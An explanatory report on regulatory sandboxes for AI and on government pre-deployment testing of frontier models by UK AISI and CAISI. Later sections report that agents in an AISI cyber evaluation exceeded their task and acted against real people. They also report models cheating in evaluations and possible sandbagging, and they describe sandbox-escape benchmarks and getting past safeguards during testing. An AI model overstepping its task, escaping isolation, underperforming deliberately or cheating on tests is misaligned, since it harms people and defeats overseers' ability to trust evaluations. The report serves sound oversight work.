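# Regulatory sandboxes and government pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models

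## What regulatory sandboxes and government pre-deployment tests are

Regulatory sandboxes and pre-deployment tests let a government examine an AI product before most people can use it. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a time-limited trial of a new product and offers the company guidance, relief from particular legal rules, or both. In a pre-deployment test, a government body evaluates an AI model before its developer releases it, usually under a voluntary agreement.

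Utah has a sandbox of this sort. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology start-up whose software renews real patients' prescriptions, under a programme that Deseret News (2026) described as a "regulatory sandbox". The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the software to process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but not to write new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or alter treatment plans. About three months into the trial, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, and the office had received two monthly reports from the company. By October 2026 Legion, Nolla and August also had medical AI pilots in Utah, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

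Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, instead tests what models can do. In April 2026 it published tests of how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, could attack computer networks. Some were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden flag. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The researchers also tested it on a simulated corporate network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps and, by their estimate, about 20 hours of human work. It completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show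 whether the model could break into a well-protected one.

Utah's officials watch one company's product to find out whether one use of AI is safe and useful enough to justify changing the rules. UK AISI's researchers try to find out what a model could do for anyone who got hold of it, including people the developer would never accept as customers. The Utah office monitors the trial under statute and can require changes to it. UK AISI, however, has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

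### The model and the system built on it

Much of this contrast comes from the difference between a model and a system. An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers that the developer sets during training. An AI system combines one or more models with written instructions, data sources, filters on inputs and outputs, an interface, and often a person who checks the result. Many different systems can run on the same model.

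Doctronic's system includes identity checks, a ban on controlled substances and a practitioner who signs off on each request. A researcher who tested only the underlying model would learn nothing about these parts of the system.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. Numan, a company with a conversational AI product for weight loss, took part in a simulated trial there. The MHRA wanted to establish when such a product legally stops being a wellness aid and becomes a medical device. Numan's product combined clinician-reviewed test results, a long memory of the user, and advice tailored to the user's condition. Each feature carried little risk alone, but together they led workshop participants to see the product as a medical device, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Testing only the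 language model would not have produced this finding, because it depended on the combination of features in the whole system.

Sandbox authorities, the regulators or offices that run sandboxes, mostly examine systems, while testing institutes mostly examine models. The distinction is blurry because a model cannot attack a network without tools, so UK AISI gives it a "scaffold", simple software through which it can act. The scaffold affects the score. In one set of cyber tests, the institute used a simple scaffold and capped the amount of text a model could process. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that both choices understate what models can do.

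A model can also change after it is tested. UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated takeover in 6 of 10 attempts instead of 3. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts. Sandbox authorities face the same problem when a company builds its product on another developer's model. Companies in the AI Airlock noted that such a model can change a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any particular update. A sandbox trial of such a product therefore partly tests a model that the company does not control.

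### From financial technology to AI

Financial regulators invented the regulatory sandbox, borrowing the word from programmers, who test unfinished code in a closed environment where it cannot damage anything else. In *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that tracks these programmes, dates their formal start to 2015. That year, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a scheme for new financial services such as digital payments and cryptocurrencies. The first firms applied in 2016.

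Regulators in telecommunications, transport, utilities and aviation then adapted the idea. Data protection authorities played an important part in extending sandboxes to AI, because AI products use personal data and the authorities had new privacy laws to interpret. Norway's authority was among those that opened one. The MHRA started the AI Airlock as a pilot in April 2024. In the same year the European Union enacted its AI Act. Article 57 requires the 27 member states to establish AI sandboxes, which had previously been optional.

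Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) counts 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries by mid-2026, including 17 in the United States and 11 in the United Kingdom. The Initiative defines a sandbox broadly, as a controlled learning environment with set conditions, timeframes and safeguards, and classes only 49 of the 90 as regulatory. Another 23 are "operational", meaning they give participants data, software or infrastructure to test with, and any organisation can run one. The remaining 18 mix the two. The count also includes programmes where AI is one technology among several, such as Japan's, which covers blockchain and robotics too. A few entries do not call themselves sandboxes. The oldest, from 2015, is precisionFDA, a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration runs.

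The Initiative's earlier count, which ran to January 2025, included 31 AI sandboxes. Most of the increase to 90 must come from wider counting, because by the Initiative's later dating, 69 of the 90 had opened before 2025. There has still been some real growth, since 38 of the 90 date from 2024 or later.

### The testing institutes and their changing names

Government testing of AI models is newer than regulatory sandboxes. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own, within the Commerce Department, the same month. The British institute had begun testing models before release by February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's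 o1. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar organisations.

These bodies also test models after release. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly examined the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the release date as 16 July, with publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) due by 27 July.

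The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It describes its task on its home page as understanding the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. By May 2024 it was publishing test results on models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and on how well developers' safeguards held up, and it still works on all of these. It has also studied whether chatbots misinform voters and how much AI helps people at work. In October 2026 it set out plans to help establish technical best practice for developers, which could later inform formal standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

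In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from its name (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. A year later, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

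By October 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches the wording of an executive order of 29 September, which, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that not every agency has followed the order. The older abbreviation, CAISI, still appears on the centre's published evaluations and is used below.

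CAISI has more duties than its British counterpart. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists assessing rival countries' systems, including for hidden backdoors, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an odd duty for a neutral tester.

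The centre's independence is also in some doubt. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, according to a press report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, two former government officials said the centre's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Associated Press also reported that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

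### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Testing institutes also use sandboxes, but in the programmers' sense of isolated computing environments where software can run without reaching anything outside. UK AISI has published a toolkit for building them. In March 2026 it released SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that measures whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) can break out of sandboxes.

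The isolation is important for protecting people outside the test. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The researchers had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring evaluations in real time. It explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

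A computing sandbox isolates software from the outside world, but a regulatory sandbox often allows a product into real use under certain conditions, as Utah's programme does. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it aims to remove regulatory barriers temporarily while it monitors the results, and stresses that an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology. Doctronic's software is limited partly by code and partly by a contract, which together set which drugs it may renew, for how many months, and who has to approve each request. Some sandbox trials, including Numan's, take place entirely in simulation, but even then the regulator is interested in how the rules would apply to the product. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the regulatory programme.

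### Whether one body could do both jobs

The two mechanisms have started to overlap. Many of the products that enter sandboxes are now built on language models, and EU governments have to set up sandboxes whether or not they have anyone who can evaluate such a model. Testing institutes can learn a good deal about a model and still know little about the clinic or bank that will use it. Could a body built for one task do the other? If not, does it lack access to the model, people with the right skills, money and computing power, or the legal authority to act on what it finds?

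## How a regulatory sandbox works, from application to exit report

Articles 57 to 59 of the EU's AI Act set out a sandbox procedure. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets those requirements, before a company can sell it. The company or an outside body carries out the assessment, depending on the product. The sandboxes exist largely to help companies work out what the requirements mean for their product before the assessment.

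Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get a national sandbox running. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the change. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the amendments as a whole to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. A government can meet the deadline by opening its own sandbox, sharing one with other member states, or joining an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage.

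The Act left the working details to the European Commission, which adopted them in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, dated 10 November 2026 and published in the EU's Official Journal the next day. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the draft the Commission released for comment in December 2025, describes each stage more fully. The Commission changed parts of the draft before adopting it, so the details below that come from the draft may differ in the final articles.

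According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. If a government opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and takes the full three months allowed for answering an application, a recruitment company would have one month of its trial before the requirements apply. The Commission encourages governments to run pilots earlier.

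### Application and selection

Suppose a start-up is building software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires that a person be able to oversee such a system, and the start-up doesn't know whether a recruiter who sees only the top 20 names counts as overseeing it. The start-up applies to the national sandbox authority, describing the company and the project.

Any company that develops or plans to develop an AI system may apply. Under the draft, the system must not yet be on the market or in use, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The authority must answer within three months, and the applicant can appeal a refusal.

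Under the draft, the authority weighs five things: whether the project faces a regulatory or practical difficulty that calls for a sandbox, how much regulators could learn from it, how far it serves the public interest, how mature and economically viable the proposal is, and how innovative the system is. Under the adopted recitals, innovation can include applying existing technology to a new use or finding a new way to comply with the law.

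The list does not include how dangerous the system might be. The start-up's best argument is that its question about human oversight is hard and that many other recruitment companies need the answer. A company with a riskier product but no difficult legal question would have a weaker case. UK AISI, by contrast, looks for models whose capabilities could do serious harm.

Small and medium-sized companies with an office in the EU get priority and pay nothing, except for unusual costs that the authority must announce in advance. The authority may charge larger companies what its services cost. The draft also required companies with no EU office to pay a fee and appoint a legal representative in the EU.

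Authorities may consider their own capacity when deciding how many applicants to accept. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (April 2026) warns that some authorities could end up with more resources than others, and that companies might choose the less stringent sandboxes. Article 58 makes choosing a lenient sandbox more tempting, because participation in any national sandbox must carry the same legal effects across the Union. Reports from lenient and strict authorities would therefore count equally in Germany or France.

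The November regulation partly addresses this concern. The draft only required authorities to take common templates into account. The adopted recitals expect authorities to apply them, and to depart from them only where a project's needs make it strictly necessary. Common templates can get authorities to ask the same questions, but can't give them all the same ability to judge the answers. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, names capacity as one of three challenges for member states, along with coordination and making the sandboxes attractive to companies.

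### The sandbox plan and the trial

Once the authority has selected the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan, which governs the rest of the process. Under the draft, the plan describes the system, sets the objectives and an end date, and lists the legal requirements that the trial will examine. It also records whether the system uses personal data. If the risks warrant them, the plan sets out safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. Either side can propose changes, but both must agree to them.

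The list of legal requirements needs particular care. If the start-up's plan covers human oversight but not training data quality, the authority has no reason to examine the data, and the exit report will be of little use on that point. Under the draft, the company also remains responsible for complying with any EU law outside the sandbox's supervision.

The start-up then develops, trains and tests its software while the authority supervises and advises. Under Article 57, the authority is to help identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to consider whether the company's measures against them work. The article doesn't specify who carries out the technical tests, so an authority could lawfully run a sandbox without evaluating any software itself. The recitals encourage authorities to offer testing facilities or refer companies to them, and to involve outside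 laboratories and EU-funded test centres.

Because the start-up's software processes applicants' personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. Article 59 lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, energy, transport and public services. The company can use personal data only if anonymised or synthetic data would be inadequate, and it must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete them afterwards. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned. A hospital software company might qualify to develop a diagnostic tool from old patient records, but the recruitment start-up almost certainly would not.

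The trial can move to real-world conditions, for example with an employer using the software on actual job applications. The authority and the start-up must first agree on specific terms and safeguards, and the plan for the real-world test becomes part of the sandbox plan. The authority can suspend the trial if a significant risk appears that the start-up cannot effectively reduce.

A company can also test a high-risk system on real users without entering a sandbox. Under Article 60 it submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If that authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This can be much quicker than waiting up to three months for a place in a sandbox and then negotiating a plan, so companies may well prefer it unless they also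 want a regulator's advice.

The Act sets no maximum length for a trial. The period must suit the complexity and scale of the project, and the authority can extend it. Under the draft, the two sides had to agree on any extension at least 30 days before the planned end.

### Written proof and the exit report

At the end of the trial, the start-up can receive two documents. One is a written proof of participation, which the authority provides on request. According to the draft, it lists the activities the start-up successfully carried out and the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and says whether the start-up completed the project.

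The authority must also write an exit report, and the draft allowed it two months. The report describes the activities, their results and the lessons learned. The draft added the legal questions that arose, how the authority and the company resolved them, and any serious incidents. In the start-up's case, the report might record that a recruiter who sees only 20 names does not exercise real oversight, and that the company changed its interface to show why the software rejected the other candidates.

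The start-up can then submit both documents in its conformity assessment. Under Article 57, market surveillance authorities and outside assessors must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". Neither phrase is precise. An assessor who has read the exit report might skip questions that the sandbox authority has already examined, but does not have to reach the same answer.

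### What a participant gains

Guidance is probably the most useful benefit for many companies. Companies usually show that they comply with EU product rules by following harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards for high-risk AI were due in 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Until the rest are published, companies have few places to ask what "human oversight" requires in practice, which makes a regulator's answers about their own products valuable.

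The second benefit is protection from administrative fines. Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act if it observes the sandbox plan and the terms of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for the law in question was actively involved in supervising the system and gave guidance on complying with that law. The start-up is therefore protected from data protection fines only if the data protection authority helped supervise the trial and advised it on compliance.

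This protection starts to matter when the start-up's software is used on real job applicants. Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The start-up therefore can't break the Act's rules while it trains and tests its software in its own office, whether or not it is in a sandbox. Once the Act applies, fines for breaching the high-risk requirements can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, a large sum for a young company.

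Data protection law, by contrast, applies as soon as the start-up handles someone's CV. If the trial stays inside the company, immunity from data protection fines may be worth more to the start-up than immunity from AI Act fines.

### What a participant does not gain

A start-up in an AI Act sandbox must still meet every requirement that applies to its product, and the authority keeps its ordinary powers to order corrections. The start-up will not be fined for an honest mistake made under supervision, but it must stop making the mistake. Article 59 comes closest to relaxing the rules, by allowing personal data to be reused for a few public purposes.

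Completing the trial is not an approval either. The recitals to the November regulation state that leaving a sandbox does not give a product a "presumption of conformity". Under that presumption, which companies get by following a harmonised standard, authorities must assume that a product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company with an exit report must still prove that its product complies by completing the conformity assessment, and the assessor can find that it does not.

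The company also stays liable for harm to other people. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant during a real-world test and the applicant has a claim under national law, the company cannot use the regulator's supervision as a defense. This seems right, because the applicant never agreed to the arrangement between the company and the authority. Because it remains liable, the company has to insure itself against lawsuits, which are probably the risk that worries it most.

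Article 57 does not extend the protection from fines to the finished product. If the start-up sells its software after the trial and the software breaks the rules, the company can face the same fines as a competitor that never entered a sandbox. The exit report might then help show that the company acted in good faith.

### Sandboxes that suspend rules

Sandboxes in other fields can go further, even in the EU. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for all types of regulatory sandbox in a recommendation. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes the recommendation as non-binding but more ambitious than it looks. Member states agreed on principles in early December. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal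 requirements. However, a recommendation can't add exemptions to the AI Act, so the recruitment start-up's position stays the same.

Utah built its AI programme around this kind of relief. The state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 created the office that supervises Doctronic's prescription renewals and allowed it to sign "regulatory mitigation agreements". An agreement can reduce civil fines, give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, and specify when it must compensate users. As enacted, the law allowed agreements of up to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. The office negotiates the terms with each company, so two participants can receive quite different relief. This suits an office that wants to learn whether a particular rule is necessary, but it relies heavily on the office's judgement.

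Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or authorisations that state law would otherwise require. The Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, runs the programme and can extend a trial for good cause. Applicants must describe the system, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they would deal with any harm. Once accepted, they report every quarter. During the trial, the state's attorney general and agencies may not punish a participant for breaking a rule that the programme has waived. The programme cannot waive the Act's prohibitions, such as those on building AI systems to incite self-harm or to produce child sexual abuse material.

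Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed a federal sandbox for AI in September 2025. Under the SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that stood in the way of an AI product. Each waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The company would have to explain what risks the waiver posed to health, safety and consumers, and how it would reduce them. The office would send the request to the agencies that enforce those regulations, and they would have 90 days to respond. If an agency didn't respond, the office could treat its silence as agreement. If an agency refused, the company could appeal to the office.

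That procedure is the bill's most questionable feature. Utah's office and Europe's sandbox authorities have to work with the regulators who know the field, but under Cruz's bill a White House office could overrule a drug or aviation regulator on whether one of its own rules was necessary. Ten years is also a very long trial. By the end, a company could have built an entire business on a waiver, and a government would find it hard to restore the rule even if the evidence favoured doing so.

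The UK government proposed its AI Growth Lab in October 2025 and asked for evidence on how to design it. The lab would let companies deploy AI products under temporarily modified rules, with supervision, in sectors such as healthcare, transport and professional services. The government asked whether a central body or individual regulators should run the lab, and suggested that successful rule changes could become permanent. It also proposed barring the lab from modifying some protections, including consumer and workers' rights. The lab would go further than the MHRA's AI Airlock, where companies explore how medical device rules apply to them but must still obey those rules.

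Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox offers no legal relief, so it is closer to a testing service than to the regulatory sandboxes in Utah and Texas. The country's media and technology regulator launched it in July 2025 with the AI Verify Foundation, which the government set up to promote AI testing. The scheme pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, which examine the finished application for problems such as leaking confidential data. In the pilot that preceded it, 17 organisations worked with 16 testing firms on applications that were already in use or close to it. The organisations joined without any promise of a waiver, which suggests that help with testing can be reason enough to take part.

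### Why a frontier developer has little reason to apply

A waiver's value to a company depends on how much the waived rule restricts it. Doctronic had a strong reason to approach Utah's office, because state law restricts who may renew a prescription. Frontier AI developers would often gain little from a waiver of the rules on releasing a model, because most countries have few such rules. They also need no licence to train one. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's permission to release a model.

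Europe is a partial exception. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and manage "systemic" risks, and those rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A developer might want protection from fines under these rules, but Articles 57 to 59 provide for trials of AI systems, not of models on their own, and the Commission supervises the rules on models through its AI Office. A national sandbox authority therefore has little to offer on the obligations that matter most to a frontier developer. The exemption for development before release also covers models, so the developer can test a new model internally without a sandbox.

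The other benefits are also less attractive to a large developer. It can afford lawyers to interpret the Act, and it would have to queue behind smaller companies. A three-month wait for an answer is long for a company that releases several models a year. It might also worry about leaving records, because under the draft, market surveillance authorities that later investigated the product could ask the sandbox authority for further information about the trial.

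A frontier developer has more reason to enter a sandbox when it launches its own regulated product. If it offered to renew prescriptions in Utah, it would face the same restrictions as Doctronic and have the same reason to seek an agreement. If it sold recruitment software in the EU, it would have to meet the high-risk requirements, and could benefit from a regulator's guidance and protection from fines during a trial with real applicants. Under the amended Act, the AI Office may open its own sandbox, which could host such a trial because it covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

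Even then, the developer can instead sell access to its model and let a start-up build the medical or recruitment product. The start-up then becomes the provider of the system, with the duty to comply and the incentive to apply for a sandbox.

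## How a government test before release works, from agreement to findings

Frontier developers may have little reason to enter a sandbox, but several let testing institutes examine their models. OpenAI did so with o1 before releasing it in December 2024, under voluntary agreements with the British and American institutes. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes were then called, described the joint test in detail. o1 is long out of date and the institutes now set much harder tasks, but their account is still a good guide to how such a test works.

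### Before the model arrives

Testers often receive a model shortly before its launch, so UK AISI does as much work as it can in advance. Staff write the tasks, decide how to score them and draft the report, including the kinds of headline findings they expect. Research directors and outside advisers then review the plan. The institute calls this "preregistration", a term medical researchers use for registering a trial's design before they collect data. According to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), the aim is to reduce the work left for the testing period and allow time for quality checks. Staff still can't finalise the wording of the prompts until they see how the model behaves.

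Testers also have to protect the developer's secrets. UK AISI gives each major company and each pre-release test its own code name, and restricts information to the people who need it.

The institute tests for risks that could do the most harm, especially where government has knowledge that others lack. According to UK AISI's website, it now researches alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and control (whether people can oversee one that doesn't), as well as dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Both new areas relate to what researchers call loss of control, in which a model acts against people's wishes and evades their attempts to stop it. The institute therefore studies whether models could copy themselves to other computers or carry out AI research without human help.

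The two institutes chose to test o1's capabilities in cyber, biology, and software and AI development. They did not assess its safeguards.

Each test should correspond to a way harm could actually happen. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read like a beginner's. UK AISI suggests taking them from real conversations between beginners and AI systems. Testers should use more than one type of hacking task, because a model that fails at one type can do well at another. Some capabilities are too dangerous to test directly, so researchers use safer substitutes and ask specialists whether these are realistic.

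### Running the tests

OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 that did not yet have all the safeguards planned for the public release. In some of the tests, the model answered questions. UK AISI has experts write a marking guide for such questions. A second language model grades the answers, after researchers have compared its marks with those of human experts. This method is fast and broad, but it doesn't resemble how people use a model.

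For the cyber tests, the American researchers gave o1 a set of 40 challenges from Cybench, a public collection drawn from four professional hacking competitions. A program described the task and the available tools to the model, ran each of o1's commands on an isolated computer, and returned the result. o1 tried each challenge ten times, and each attempt ended when it found the hidden flag or had used 100 messages.

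o1 succeeded in 35% of its attempts, but it solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, a measure that researchers call Pass@10. Pass@10 is the more relevant figure when an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, because one success is enough. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

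For comparison, the institutes ran the same challenges on models that the public could already use, including two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a new model is no better than one that has been available for months, releasing it probably adds little risk. By the same measure, the best of the earlier models solved 14 of the 40 Cybench challenges (35%), and o1 solved 18. Under the formula in the institutes' report, o1's score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Its four-challenge lead is therefore fairly weak evidence that it was better at hacking, although the evidence is somewhat stronger than the standard error alone suggests because both models attempted the same challenges.

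Scores also don't measure how closely a challenge resembles a real attack. Specialists from the US institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore read the records of o1's attempts. They commented on how realistic the challenges were and on the model's strengths and weaknesses.

UK AISI also uses expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model themselves. They might take it through the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. In a human uplift study, researchers measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. These studies give the most direct evidence of how much a model would help an attacker, but they take too long to run for every risk.

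In 2024 UK AISI was piloting three tiers of testing to make the best use of limited time. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they produce worrying results, staff spend another one to two weeks on manual work, such as developing new attacks and doing some expert red teaming. A large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps a human uplift study. The slower tests may never start if the automated ones miss something. UK AISI did not yet know how reliably results from one tier could substitute for results from the next.

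### Capability elicitation

Capability elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so it could fail a challenge by writing a command incorrectly, even if its method for breaking into the target was correct. A tester who took that failure as proof of inability would make o1 look safer than it was.

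The institutes' staff first ran o1 on a set of practice tasks and changed the prompts and software to fix the problems they found. They then ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so they made more changes using the practice tasks and ran the full set again. UK AISI keeps practice tasks separate from test tasks because tuning prompts to the test tasks can overstate a model's ability. Even after two rounds, the institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher.

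Testers can also give the model extra training on a subject, build better software around it, or find ways past its safeguards, since an automated score can count a refusal as a failure. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use among the problems found in a review of 6,390 test records.

A test's results can depend on how long testers let the model work. They usually set a limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In a 2026 study with the security company Irregular, UK AISI found that about 8% of its cyber tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, according to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which could move it past a threshold for dangerous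 capability.

Success rates in that study rose by roughly the same amount each time the token limit doubled. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling in the institute's example adds a little over 5 percentage points. If a tester stops while the score is still rising, the result is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Token limits can also distort comparisons between models, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With a limit of 50 million, they succeed at the same rate on tasks that would take about 14 hours. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit. Extra tokens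 help most on tasks where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and these tasks include hacking.

Failing a test is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than passing one, because the testers may have run out of time or ideas. Attackers can spend months after a model's release finding better methods. A model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and the AI Security Institute has tested ten methods of detecting it. The institute also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026, so testers have to check good results as well as poor ones.

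Officials running a regulatory sandbox rarely face this problem, because a company such as Doctronic wants its product to perform well in front of them.

### What goes back to the developer

The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before it released o1 on 5 December 2024, and published their report on 18 December. A developer that receives findings early can still change the model before release. For example, if testers get past a safeguard, they can describe the attack so that the developer can block it.

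UK AISI doesn't want to reveal its full methods and seeks guarantees that companies won't log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train a later model on them, even by accident, and that model's score would then mean very little.

The o1 report also carries a disclaimer that readers should not treat its results as a sign that the model is safe or suitable for release. UK AISI considered the science too immature for its evaluations to serve as certification. An EU sandbox exit report has more legal value than the o1 report because the company can use it to speed up a conformity assessment.

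### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to the company's major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that these memoranda are not legally binding. They also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and covered only two developers.

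The institute, by then called CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also renegotiated its existing agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told reporters that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The five developers with agreements did not include Meta.

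The May announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

The renegotiation changed both the membership and the emphasis. The 2024 announcement presented the work as a way to make AI safe and trustworthy. By 2026, CAISI was also expected to keep the government informed about "the state of international AI competition".

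### The British arrangements

UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation, which it has arranged company by company. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models before release. In December 2025, it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, expanding an existing collaboration. Its partnership with Microsoft, which covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, dates from the same day in May 2026 as CAISI's announcement. The 2024 agreement between the two governments provides for the institutes to share access to models, exchange research and transfer staff.

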